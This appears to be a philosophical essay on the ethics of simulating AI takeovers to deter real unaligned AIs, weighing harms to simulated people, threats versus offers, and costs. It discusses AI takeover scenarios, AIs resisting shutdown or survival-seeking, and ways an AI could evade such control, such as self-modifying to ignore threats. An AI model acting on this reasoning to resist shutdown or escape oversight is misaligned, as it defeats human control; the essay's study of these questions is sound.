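In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin challenged the idea that a good enough life makes up for the harms that come with it. She imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighboring island. They are already comfortable, and he can't contact them. He flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone, but one breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation.

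You may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car, because you are saving him from something worse. Shiffrin argues that you may not break it just to give him a benefit. The simulated woman was in no danger before the simulators created her, so her life and afterlife are benefits that don't save her from anything worse, and her terror during the takeover is like the broken arm.

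Shiffrin thought that having children is morally riskier than people suppose, and that parents can owe their children something for the harms of life, but she didn't condemn parenthood. If the same is true of simulators, they owe the afterlife to everyone they expose to harm, whether or not those people are grateful. They couldn't use the gladness rule to tell when they had met this obligation, because someone can be glad of the gold before anyone has acknowledged the broken arm.

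A defender can point out that ordinary parents also expose their children to illness, grief and death without asking them. If that is permissible without offering the children an afterlife, it is hard to see why creating simulated minds and offering them one would be wrong. The comparison works well for the ordinary risks of a simulated life but less well for the takeover, because parents don't usually have a child in order to expose it to a killer.

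Another defense is that the simulators can't have harmed the woman by creating her, since she would otherwise never have lived. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* introduces the puzzle with an imaginary boy, Jimmy, who has a painful, debilitating and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. We tend to think that people deserve damages only if they have been harmed, and it is unclear whether Jimmy has been.

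Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the non-identity problem. Parents who wait to have a healthier child have a different child. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* explains that this is because a child conceived at another time would develop from a different egg and sperm. In the same way, if the civilization had given its simulation a gentler history, other people would have met and had other children, so the woman in the harsher version can't complain that she missed out on the gentler one.

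But the non-identity problem may excuse the simulators only for creating her, not for standing by once the simulation is running. Nobody could have treated Jimmy's condition, whereas the simulators can stop the AI whenever they like. If they let it destroy her city for the sake of the test, they leave her worse off than if they had stepped in, and she is the same woman either way.

Many philosophers also think it can be wrong to create someone even if that person isn't worse off as a result. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. On this principle, the simulators should choose the gentlest world that still serves their purpose. The principle doesn't settle whether they should run a simulation at all, because that choice changes how many people live.

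In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) found that claims of harm by birth can rarely meet the conditions in the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's theory of harm. They proposed a principle of parental responsibility as another basis for holding that having children in extremely bad conditions is wrong. *Wrongful Life* (2004) argues that deliberately creating someone is wrong if you can expect their life to be of very poor quality, even if it would be worth living on balance and you couldn't have had a better-off child instead.

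If there is a threshold, a lot depends on whether a simulated person's life includes the afterlife. A boy who dies at six in a simulated takeover has had a short and frightening life, which might well fall below the threshold. If he then lives happily for ten thousand years, the six years are only a bad beginning. The afterlife helps the simulators much more against this objection than against Shiffrin's.

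### If happy lives don't count in favor

David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. On this view, the simulators harm everyone they create, and no afterlife can change that, because if those minds had never existed, nobody would have missed out on the afterlife.

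Most people find Benatar's conclusion so hard to believe that they take it as evidence against his argument. Even if he is right, the simulations might be permissible, because preventing harm to others can sometimes justify a harm. Benatar himself considers whether a population that is dying out may have a few more children so that the last generation suffers less, and he doesn't rule it out.

A milder and more popular view is that we have strong reason not to create miserable people, but no similar reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Johann Frick offered an explanation in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020). If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make promises just so you can keep them. Likewise, anyone who creates a person has a reason to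 make sure that person's life goes well, but this is no reason to create anyone.

This asymmetry makes the simulators' rare failures much more important. Suppose they run 1,000 simulations of eight billion people each, and the gladness rule fails for one person in a million. Of the eight trillion people they create, eight million will wish they had never been created. If happy lives don't count in favor of creating anyone, the trillions of grateful people can't make up for this. Only the benefit to people in lost worlds can. The simulators could let those eight million end their lives, which would limit their misery but wouldn't make them glad to have lived.

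A defender has to hope that a superintelligence can make failures extremely rare. That hope may be reasonable for ordinary unhappiness, since the civilization has plenty of time and resources to fix it. It is less reasonable for people with Ivan's objection, who are unhappy about something no one can fix.

### Ten deaths for every person saved

Even if everyone ends up grateful, many people may die first. Matolcsi leaves the number of simulations open. If 1,000 simulations put eight trillion people at risk, and 1% of them die before the simulators step in, 80 billion people would die, ten times the population of one lost world.

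The number of deaths per person protected is *n·f*/*L*, where *n* is the number of simulations, *f* is the share of people in them who die, and *L* is the number of lost worlds protected. This assumes that every world has the same population and that the deterrent works.

| Simulations | Share who die | Lost worlds protected | Simulated deaths | People protected | Deaths per person protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
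| 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 80 billion | 8 billion | 10 |
| 50 | 1% | 1 | 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 800 million | 8 billion | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 80 billion | 400 billion | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 8 billion | 400 billion | 0.02 |

The last row, which uses the debate's example of a hundred simulations and fifty lost worlds, looks far better than the first. But if the deterrent has only a one in ten chance of changing what real AIs do, the expected number of deaths per person protected is ten times higher in every row.

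The civilization can also save lives by running fewer simulations and offering more planets in each. For an AI that values resources linearly, one simulation with a prize of 10,000 planets is as good a deterrent as 1,000 simulations with prizes of ten. At a 1% death rate, the single simulation would kill 80 million people instead of 80 billion. Matolcsi prefers many simulations because he doubts that the AI will calculate so precisely, and he thinks it may take the offer more seriously if most AIs in its position are simulated. In the comments, he compares a million simulations offering ten planets each with a single one offering ten million. At the same death rate, the million simulations would kill 80 trillion people. A civilization that cared about its simulated people should want very good evidence that the extra simulations made a difference.

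One per cent may also be too low. Matolcsi expects that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction to seize power, even if it meant to spare the survivors. It would lose part of its reward, but that loss is tiny compared with a better chance of getting the universe. He thinks it might bomb the United States, though he doubts it would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason. If a takeover killed a quarter of the population, two trillion people would die across 1,000 simulations. A real AI that behaved the same way would kill two billion, so the deterrent would save only six billion people in each lost world.

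These figures leave out deaths from other causes. About 60 million of Earth's eight billion people (0.75%) die each year, so a simulation that starts five years before the takeover would include about 300 million ordinary deaths, nearly four times as many as a takeover that kills 1%. Barry Dainton, in *Natural Evil: The Simulation Solution* (2020), argued that if our world is a simulation, its makers are responsible for its diseases and earthquakes. The simulators can't abolish cancer without giving the AI a clue that its world isn't real, but they can reduce the number of ordinary deaths by starting the simulation as late as possible.

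Stepping in earlier would help most with AIs that refuse the deal. If the simulators can read an AI's plans before it acts, they can stop it before anyone dies. Stepping in early is harder with an AI that kills during the takeover and then spares everyone else, because Matolcsi's terms tie its reward to how many people it kills and to what it does afterwards. The simulators have to let it act to learn either. They could still remove each victim at the moment of the attack, leave an unfeeling body behind, and wake the victim somewhere else, while the AI believes it has killed them.

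If the afterlife begins without a gap, it may be misleading to call a simulated death a death. But the pain and fear beforehand are real, and so is the grief of the survivors, who don't know that anyone has been saved. A civilization that could remove people before they were hurt would have little excuse for waiting.

### Using people to protect others

The simulators create these people for the benefit of someone else. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a deterrence simulation seems at first to treat eight billion people that way. But Kant's rule allows us to use people as means in some cases. For example, you use a taxi driver to get to the station, and you do him no wrong if he agrees and you pay him.

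Some parents have had a child partly to save another. Adam Nash was born in 2000 after doctors had tested embryos so that blood from his umbilical cord could treat his sister Molly, who had a rare inherited anemia. Many people accept cases like this because taking the blood didn't harm Adam and his parents also wanted him for his own sake. At the other extreme, a couple in an example Gregory Kavka published in 1982 conceives a child only because a slaveholder will pay them for it. Almost everyone thinks the couple acts wrongly, even if the child's life is worth living and he would never have existed otherwise.

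The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes parents as custodians, whose rights and duties aim at the child's welfare and are justified by it. A simulator who stepped in early and gave everyone a good afterlife could claim to have taken on similar duties, and would be closer to the Nash family than to Kavka's couple. But the purpose of the simulation conflicts with these duties. A parent may let her child give blood, but she may not satisfy her curiosity by leaving him alone with someone who might kill him.

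The simulators need an AI that could kill people and has to choose whether to do so, but they don't need anyone to die. The deaths are therefore a side effect of the test, and many moral theories judge side effects less harshly than intended harms. This helps the simulators' case only if they have kept the harm as low as they can, which again favors few simulations and early rescue.

### Deceiving them about their world

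Simulated people believe they live on an ordinary planet in an ordinary universe. David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that people in a thorough simulation would be much less mistaken than they seem. He thinks virtual objects are real, although they are made of bits. A simulated woman who thinks there is a table in front of her is right that the table is there and wrong only about what it is fundamentally made of.

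Even if Chalmers is right, she might be wrong about important things. If the simulation started a few years ago with memories already in place, the mother she remembers from her childhood may never have lived. She also doesn't know that someone who could save her is watching, or that her dead son is alive somewhere else. She might reasonably resent the people who let her mourn him.

Research ethics offers a standard for judging deterrence simulations. Psychologists sometimes deceive the people they study, but the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deception about research that they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A deterrence simulation would seriously violate this rule. The simulators could explain everything afterwards, as psychologists do, but that wouldn't mean the simulated minds had consented to years of real fear.

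The AI has less to complain about, because if it correctly estimates the chance that it is simulated, the fake environment hasn't misled it about that chance. One commenter warned that tricking a young superintelligence could bring retaliation from older ones. Matolcsi replied that he isn't trying to make the AI act against its interests, since the deals he offers are good from its point of view. That is a fair answer if the AI accepts the deal. But an AI that refuses because it mistakes the simulation for base reality loses ten planets through an error the simulators tried hard to cause.

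### Tampering with the AI's reasoning

Matolcsi also considers interfering with the AI's thinking. An AI might calculate that humans almost never succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, and conclude that there are too few simulators to worry about. To prevent this, the simulators could make some simulated AIs believe that the chance of success is very low when it isn't. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have to wonder whether someone had planted it.

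Matolcsi is rightly uneasy about this kind of tampering with created minds. An AI that sees a false sky can still reason about whether the sky is false, but if the simulators corrupt its reasoning, it loses its only way of finding out. They would also be testing a choice that they had partly made for it. If the planted belief led an AI to refuse the deal, they would be withholding its planets because of their own interference. They could give it the planets anyway, but that would reward a refusal.

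Matolcsi thinks that other methods would achieve much of the same effect without tampering. The simulators could run some worlds where people are worse at cooperating and less prepared for AI than we are, so that an AI in a world like ours would suspect that more competent civilizations exist elsewhere. They could also simulate an Earth in a much smaller universe, which would suggest to the AI that the simulators' universe is far bigger and richer than its own. The small universe is better for the people inside, who lose nothing by having fewer distant galaxies. A badly organized world could mean worse government and more accidents for eight billion people, and the simulators would have chosen this deliberately.

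If the simulators give up tampering with the AI's thoughts, the rest of the illusion has to be better. Matolcsi's answer to the worry that a convincing simulation may be impossible relies partly on being able to interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. The critic who still doubted that an invented world could fool a superintelligence made an exception for simulators who intercept the AI's internal checks, but he thought this would strain any trade with it.

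### What do the simulators owe the AI afterwards?

Matolcsi thinks the civilization has obligations even to an AI that refuses the deal, since the civilization created it for its own reasons. He doubts that these obligations include eternal life. Keeping the AI running on a server would cost very little, though an AI that wanted a universe of paperclips might find that a poor substitute. The AI has to be glad it exists, which is a much lower standard than being content with what it got.

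Some of the people it killed may object to their killer living in comfort. The gladness rule requires the simulators to satisfy them too, and the simplest way is probably to keep the AI where it can never trouble them again. The victims could also reasonably blame the simulators, who put the AI in that position and did not stop it.

The rule is hardest to reconcile with Matolcsi's terms for AIs that care only about survival or a limited task. He would switch off at least three in four of those that don't cooperate. An AI that would otherwise never have existed may gain from a 25% chance of survival, so he can say that creating it was good for it in expectation. But it is hard to see how the ones that are switched off *end up* glad that they exist. An AI that leaves people safe and free but doesn't hand over power to an aligned successor gets better odds, since the simulators toss a coin to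 decide whether it lives. But it has a stronger complaint, because the same conduct would earn a paperclip maximizer ten planets.

The civilization could switch a simulated AI off without deleting it. Matolcsi would already save the code of an AI that chose not to scheme, so that he could revive and reward it after training had changed its values. Bostrom and Shulman recommended storing enough information about today's most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later. But an AI that cares about survival has less reason to hand over power if it knows that someone will eventually wake it up, because being switched off then hardly matters to it. The civilization would have to choose between giving such AIs a strong incentive to hand over power and treating them ethically. It would do better to give every such AI a modest but secure existence and offer the cooperative ones something more, even if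 fewer of them handed over power as a result.

Other AIs may want things that nobody should give them. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is more likely than a miserable one, because an AI that has learned from human data may have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. If it wants to fill its planets with rats on heroin, he would let it. If it loves hunting foxes, he would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted only robot foxes that can't feel. The AI would find the robots less authentic, but the extra planets might make up for that.

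When a goal is too terrible for the civilization to fund, Matolcsi would still promise to reveal himself and negotiate honestly, once the AI had bound itself to leave the humans in its universe alone. The deal should be worth as much to the AI as ten planets devoted to what it wanted, and be morally acceptable to the civilization. He would offer considerably more if the AI also gave up the worst of its plans for the rest of its universe. He admits that compromise may be impossible with some AIs. An AI that wants nothing except other people's suffering can't be given what it wants, so it might never be glad to exist, and the gladness rule would then forbid simulators to create it. If they discovered its goals only after starting to run it, they would already have broken the rule, and they would owe it whatever harmless existence it could tolerate, or to shut it down if it preferred that.

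### Paying AIs that aliens built

A civilization could avoid most of these problems by not creating any minds. Nate Soares, the critic whose earlier post Matolcsi's essay answers, suggested that surviving humans could ask every unaligned AI they met in space whether it had saved copies of the species that built it. If it had, the humans could trade a star for the copies, bring the aliens back, and help them flourish. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to preserve its makers, even if it was certain that nobody was simulating it.

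The civilization wouldn't have to deceive anyone or tamper with any minds. Unlike simulators who hide and watch a young species lose control, it could prevent every takeover it reached in time and pay only where it arrived too late. Another commenter thought that, by common-sense morality, running simulations for this purpose wouldn't be acceptable, but rescuing aliens who would have done the same for us would be perfectly normal.

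However, Soares's version gives up much of what Matolcsi wanted. Matolcsi wants people to stay physically alive and free on Earth, but an AI that expects to sell copies could scan everyone's brain and then kill them. The civilization could offer a star only for living makers who had kept their freedom, and less for copies. This would restore the incentive, but the AI would have to look after its makers until a buyer arrived. That could take a long time, since Matolcsi guesses that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away.

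There may also be no civilization within reach that would reward a real AI for sparing anyone, and an AI that worked this out would lose its reason to do so. A civilization that runs simulations can decide how many AIs to reward, but one that rewards only real AIs is limited to those it finds. It could offer each of them more, which would be enough for an AI that values resources linearly, but not for one that would spare people only if it thought it was probably in a simulation.

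Soares also doubted that all the buyers would be kind. Some aliens might want copies of people for purposes those people would hate, and an AI that cared only about the price would sell to them. A civilization that wanted to protect the people of lost worlds would have to outbid these buyers.

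## Is the offer a reward or a threat?

An AI can have a reason to spare people because someone will reward it for doing so, or because someone will hurt it if it doesn't. If anyone can wrong an AI at all, simulators who deliberately set back whatever it cares about wrong it much more gravely than simulators who merely decline to give it planets. Threats may also fail to work. Many decision theorists expect a capable agent to ignore them, since giving in invites more. If a deterrence simulation amounts to a threat, the AIs in lost worlds may ignore it, in which case the simulators will have hurt their own AIs for nothing.

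Matolcsi rejects threats in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He wants every simulated AI to benefit from being created, partly because he thinks this is right and partly so that his proposal won't count as a threat in decision theory. Whether he succeeds depends on what the AI wants and on what you compare its situation with.

### Two ways to define a threat

Robert Nozick gave the best-known philosophical account in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, someone threatens you if he will make you worse off for refusing than you would be in the normal or expected course of events. He makes you an offer if he will make you better off than that for agreeing. A mugger threatens you because you would normally walk home unharmed, while an employer makes you an offer because you wouldn't normally get her money.

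"Expected" can mean what would probably happen or what morally ought to happen, and Nozick constructed cases where these differ. In one, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. In another, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will stop selling to him unless he beats somebody up. This is a threat compared with the sales the customer relies on, even though the dealer has no duty to sell anyone drugs. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

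The normal course of events is hard to define for a simulated AI, because without the simulators it wouldn't exist. If nonexistence is the baseline, the simulators can threaten to delete the AI unless it does whatever they demand, and describe the few minutes it has already enjoyed as a gift. The couple in Kavka's example, who conceive a child for a slaveholder, could defend themselves the same way. A better baseline is what the simulators owe an AI once they have made it, or what they normally give AIs like it, whichever the AI would prefer.

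In the debate about AI, a *threat in the technical sense* is a proposal whose target would be better off if the proposer weren't disposed to make it. Soares describes the typical case as committing to ruin someone's day, even though doing so would leave you worse off, to make them do what you want. If you knew they would refuse whatever you did, you would have no reason to make that commitment.

This definition ignores what anyone owes to anyone else. Suppose a boatman will rescue a drowning man only in exchange for the man's life savings, and would otherwise have sailed past. He is making a threat by Nozick's account, because he ought to rescue the man anyway. He isn't making one in the technical sense, because the man would drown without the proposal.

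The technical sense matters because an agent that chooses policies can adopt one of always refusing to give in to threats. Anyone who can predict this has no reason to threaten it. An agent that follows causal decision theory can't protect itself this way, because once it faces a credible threat, it gives in whenever that leaves it better off than refusing.

Some people might carry out their threats even knowing that it would achieve nothing. Soares expects a capable AI to refuse their demands too. If it gave in to stubborn people, others would have a reason to make themselves stubborn, even by damaging their own minds and hiding the evidence. This is only his strong guess about the agents an AI is likely to meet, and he allows that an AI would give in if none of them would exploit that.

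### An AI that wants paperclips

A paperclip maximizer doesn't care where its paperclips are or who makes them. If nobody were disposed to run deterrence simulations, an aligned civilization would have no reason to make more paperclips than it used. With the simulations, each AI that accepts the deal gets ten planets to fill with paperclips. An AI that refuses loses nothing by its own standards, because without the simulations the civilization would have used those planets for something else. The simulators do stop an AI that refuses, but the world it was about to convert existed only because they had built it.

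So the proposal isn't a threat in the technical sense. It isn't one by Nozick's account either, because the civilization doesn't owe a paperclip maximizer ten planets and wouldn't normally give them to it.

Soares thinks the simulations themselves make no difference to this AI, because it cares only about the total payment. He thinks the number of copies matters only to an AI with a different kind of goal, and that such an AI should see the scheme as a threat.

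### An AI that cares about the average

Soares gives the example of an AI that cares only about its own experiences. It is running in several places at once, so it wants the average experience of its copies to be as good as possible. Suppose a reward signal that can't go above 1 measures its experience. If the AI takes over a world in base reality, it can hold the signal at 1 for as long as is physically possible.

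Now some people who survived elsewhere announce that they will run a huge number of copies of the AI and give low rewards to those that betray their humans. In Soares's version, if the AI gave in, it would end up with many copies whose rewards average about 0.5. If it is the sort of AI that refuses, and people therefore don't bother making the copies, it very likely has a single copy with a reward of 1, so it does better by refusing.

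Matolcsi's terms are far gentler, but the same thing happens. In the earlier example of fifty real AIs and a hundred simulated ones, suppose this AI values life on a server at 0.6 and life with ten planets at 0.9. The figures are invented, and only their order matters.

- If nobody runs simulations, the average is 1.
- If the simulations run and every AI accepts the deal, the average is about 0.93.
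- If the simulations run and every AI refuses, the average is about 0.73.

The AI would rather nobody had made the proposal, even if it accepts and the simulators deliver the full reward, so the proposal is a threat in the technical sense. To make it an offer, the simulators would have to give each copy more than it could get by winning a universe, which already gives the maximum reward of 1.

Matolcsi's promise that every AI will profit from being alive doesn't help, because a copy on a server may be glad to exist and still lower the average. Judging a population by its average welfare creates a similar problem in population ethics, where adding a happy person makes things worse whenever everyone else is happier.

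An AI of this type refuses only if it thinks in terms of policies. If it reasons causally, it takes the number of simulations as fixed, sees that accepting raises the average from 0.73 to 0.93, and accepts. A commenter disputed Matolcsi's view that many people reason causally, citing how people respond to threats. People often resist a bully when giving in would harm them less, though this might reflect anger more than a theory of choice.

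Matolcsi replied to Soares that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximizers, not with AIs that average their experiences, and that he never threatens to destroy anyone's paperclips. This is a good answer for the AIs he has in mind. But the people in a lost world didn't choose which kind of AI took over, and if theirs cares about averages and chooses policies rather than individual actions, it will ignore the deal.

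The deal still wouldn't be cruel to the simulated copies, who would get their servers. But an AI can have good strategic reasons to ignore a proposal even if it wrongs nobody.

An AI that is always miserable because the universe hasn't yet been turned into paperclips is a harder case. Matolcsi suggests that it might treat the creation of other miserable AIs as a threat and refuse to give in. Simulators would then have a strategic reason not to create such an AI, in addition to the gladness rule, which already forbids it.

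### An AI that wants only to survive

Under Matolcsi's graded terms, an AI that wants only to survive has a 100%, 50% or at most 25% chance of surviving, depending on how much it cooperates. The table applies these terms to the same fifty real AIs and hundred simulated ones, with the lowest chance set at 25%. It assumes that an AI that has taken over a real world survives whatever it does, even if it hands over power, because its successor has to protect it.

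| What the AIs do | Real AIs that survive | Simulated AIs that survive | Total | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs simulations | 50 of 50 | none exist | 50 | 100% |
| Refuse to cooperate | 50 of 50 | 25 of 100 | 75 | 50% |
| Leave people safe and free | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Hand over power | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 | 150 | 100% |

The total rises with every row, and no individual AI does worse because of the simulations. The real ones survive in every case, and the simulated ones get a chance they would not otherwise have had. If the AI thinks like this, the proposal is an offer rather than a threat.

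But an AI that doesn't know which of the 150 it is will look at the last column. The simulators' existence lowers its chance of surviving from 100% to 50% if it carries on as it would have without them, and it has to give up its whole world to get back to 100%. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" is in a similar position, since the most he can buy is the safety he had before the gang arrived. By this reckoning, the proposal is a threat in the technical sense.

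"My own survival" is too vague a goal to settle which column matters. The AI might want as many copies as possible to survive, or it might want to be confident that it will survive. Its makers probably never asked which, and may not have known that they were choosing between an AI that would welcome the scheme and one that would resent it.

### Is a withheld survival a punishment?

Matolcsi could say that he doesn't punish the AIs he switches off, because he gave them their lives and never promised they would be long. Similarly, he writes that the simulators wouldn't punish an AI that builds a miserable being to test whether anyone is watching, but the AI might not get the server that they usually give even to AIs that refuse to cooperate.

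Nozick's example of the drug dealer raises a difficulty for this. The dealer had no duty to sell, but his customer had come to rely on him, so saying he would cut the customer off was a threat. If simulators usually give uncooperative AIs a server, then getting a server is part of the normal course of events. A paperclip maximizer that wipes out its simulated humans gets a server, though it has little use for one. An AI that does the same but wants only to survive faces at least a 75% chance of being switched off. The simulators withhold the server from this second AI because it wants the server so much.

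The reason for withholding something also matters. The civilization has other uses for ten planets, so it would keep them whether or not this influenced anyone. A server uses almost no resources by comparison. If simulators switch off an AI that they could safely keep, they gain mainly an effect on other AIs' calculations. Making an AI that has already refused worse off in order to influence others looks very much like punishment.

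Simulators could replace the lottery by guaranteeing every uncooperative AI a limited existence, say a million years on a server, and letting only those that cooperate survive forever. If a million years is all the simulators owe, then on Nozick's account the extra time is an offer rather than a threat, provided that they never make it their normal practice to run AIs forever.

The change might not weaken the incentive much for an AI that wants to last indefinitely. But an AI that judges the scheme by its own chance of surviving forever would still prefer a world without simulators. In that case the two definitions give different answers, and we should use Nozick's for the moral question, because simulators can treat an AI decently even if it would prefer that they had never thought of the scheme.

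### An AI that refuses to understand

Nelson's original scheme was openly a threat to shut the AI down before it finished its calculation. In 2010, a commenter proposed that the AI could escape the threat by changing itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind. Nelson's friendly AI would then simulate the other AI, find that it had made this change, and have nothing to gain by threatening it. The commenter called the reasons "Schellingian", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who had pointed out that a threat is useless against someone who can't receive it.

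One reply was that an AI benefits from making itself deaf to the simulators only if they then give up. If they intend to punish deaf AIs too, an AI may realize this and decide not to become deaf.

Another commenter worked out when deafness would pay. Let *G* be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it spares the Earth, *B* its chance if it converts the Earth into computing hardware, and *N* the chance that it isn't in a simulation. A deaf AI always converts the Earth, so it succeeds only if nobody is simulating it, and its overall chance is *B·N*. An AI that can still be deterred has a chance of *G*. Deafness pays only when

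*B·N* > *G*.

Suppose *B* is 0.99 and *G* is 0.9. If the AI has a one in three chance of being real, deafness reduces its chance of success from 90% to 33%. Deafness would improve its chances only if it were more than about 91% sure that it was real. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument.

The calculation is correct, but it relies on a disputed assumption that *N* is fixed, so that simulators run and punish deaf AIs as often as hearing ones. If they simulate only AIs that can be deterred, a deaf AI is certainly real, *N* is 1, and deafness is the better choice because 0.99 is more than 0.9. The threat therefore depends on simulators continuing to punish AIs that can't respond to it, which a civilization that cared about those AIs would be the least likely to do.

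Matolcsi's offer gives a paperclip maximizer no such reason to make itself ignore such offers. If all such AIs did so and simulators then lost interest in them, the fifty real ones would keep fifty planets they would otherwise have given up, but they would lose the thousand planets that the civilization would have given to the hundred simulated ones.

It may also be too late for an AI to avoid learning about the offer. The objection is about a mind that can redesign itself before it learns anything about the world. An AI that has learned from human writing may have read about Nelson's promise long before it could edit itself, and would have to make itself forget it.

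### A deterrent without a reward

A much more recent proposal offers the AI no reward. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) describes Simulation Theology, a constructed worldview that developers would teach to an AI. In this worldview, an optimizer in base reality runs our universe as a simulation and uses human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. If humans died out or lost their freedom, the simulation would be worthless to the optimizer, which would probably end it, and the AI with it.

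The AI is supposed to have three reasons to behave well: the world exists for humanity, the AI's own existence depends on humanity's, and the optimizer sees everything the AI does. Habdank expresses the deterrent as an inequality. A harmful plan is irrational for the AI when *p·q·L* > *G*, where *p* is the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* is the chance that the plan would provoke the optimizer, *L* is the value the AI places on the world's continuing, and *G* is what the AI would gain from the plan.

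If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, the AI should hold back whenever it values the world's continuing more than twenty times as much as the gain. However, it isn't meant to work out *q*. Human history includes much harm that didn't end the simulation, so the optimizer must tolerate some harm, but the AI can't tell how much.

Ending the simulation may not be a threat. Nozick distinguished threats from warnings. An employer who says he will close his factory if the workers unionize is threatening them if he would close it to stop the union, but only warning them if he would close it because it would no longer make money. The optimizer in Simulation Theology is more like the second employer, because it would end a useless simulation to save resources whether or not this influenced any AI. Simulators who switch off an AI that wants to survive are more like the first.

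The developers' position is less comfortable, since they would choose the worldview partly because an AI might fear its consequences. Habdank would have them tell the AI that the worldview is a constructed hypothesis, and wants fear to be only a backstop. An AI that behaves well out of fear will stop doing so once it no longer believes the worldview, and if AIs have interests, there is a moral reason not to frighten them.

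The paper reports no results, but it proposes an experiment that would train otherwise identical models on the full worldview, on each of its parts, and on a threat of shutdown alone. If the worldview worked only through the threat, Habdank would count that against the worldview.

Habdank also refuses to promise the AI any reward, arguing that this would encourage it to seek power and to resist being shut down before it could collect. This is a fair worry about Matolcsi's scheme, which rewards AIs for what they do after seizing a planet. Matolcsi tries to address it by giving at least as large a reward to AIs that could have schemed and didn't. Simulation Theology also gives an AI no reason to resist its own shutdown, because the world goes on without it, whereas under Matolcsi's graded terms the AI has to worry about being switched off.

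But Simulation Theology depends only on the AI's willingness to entertain the idea. In Matolcsi's scheme, the aligned civilization would really run simulations, so an AI that demanded evidence could at least reason about how many there were likely to be.

### If it is right to threaten, is it right to punish?

Suppose a civilization's ancestors had used a threat anyway, as Nelson did, because they were desperate. Philosophers studied a similar problem during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's population. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka thought it could be right to have this intention if it was very likely to prevent the attack, even though acting on it would be wrong.

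He added that a good and rational person might be unable to form such an intention without first corrupting her own values, because she would know that she had no good reason to carry it out. An aligned civilization that wanted to make credible threats would also have to choose between its values and the threats, and an AI in a lost world could reasonably guess that the civilization had kept its values and dropped the threats.

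David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka's separation of the intention from the act. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention because of its expected benefits, it is also rational to carry it out, even if the deterrent has failed. On this view, if Nelson's threat was a good bet in 2007, it could be rational to shut down the simulated AI that ignored it.

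Kavka's argument can't justify carrying out the punishment, because he thinks the act remains wrong even when intending it is permissible. Even his case for the intention fits deterrence simulations badly. A country with nuclear weapons hopes never to use them, and if deterrence works, nobody dies. Simulators, however, repeatedly give AIs the chance to refuse. If 90 of 100 simulated AIs give in, the simulators still have ten to punish, however well the threat is working in lost worlds.

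Gauthier's argument seems more promising for them, but it concerns what is rational given an agent's aims, which may still be impermissible. It also applies only if the threat was worth making. If capable AIs ignore threats, the ancestors had little to gain from making this one, so there is no justified intention to carry out.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier himself retreated to the view that you should stick to a plan only if you can still expect to do better than if you had never adopted it. A threat that has failed doesn't pass this test. The simulators could reply that their threat has failed only in this simulation and may be succeeding in lost worlds. That reply works only if a real AI is clever enough to take over a planet and work out what distant simulators would do, but not clever enough to adopt a policy of ignoring threats.

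The simulators might instead say that the AI deserves to suffer, since it has killed people and, unlike the civilians in Kavka's example, isn't innocent. But that argument relies on desert, so Kavka and Gauthier would be irrelevant to it. It would also be an odd argument from simulators who created the AI, gave it a chance to kill and watched it do so. They may have to confine it to protect others, but they can do this without making it suffer.

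Matolcsi's main offer needs no such defense. If the civilization regrets its promise when the time comes to keep it, it can still give the paperclip maximizer ten planets without hurting anyone.

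## What would the simulations and the payments cost?

An aligned civilization that ran deterrence simulations would spend resources on two things, which a commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* called the Base Cost and the Bribe Cost. The Base Cost covers running a simulated world and then treating everyone in it decently. The Bribe Cost is whatever the AI receives on top of that. The Base Cost is probably trivial unless the simulators have to use real planets. The Bribe Cost depends on what an AI loses by sparing people and on how many civilizations align their AI, and it can range from a negligible fraction of the universe to more than all of it.

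### Running a simulated world

The best-known estimate of the computing needed is in Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each. He concluded that simulating all human thought to date would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His inputs multiply out to about ten times that, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. He also cited an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate all of that thought in a tiny fraction of a second.

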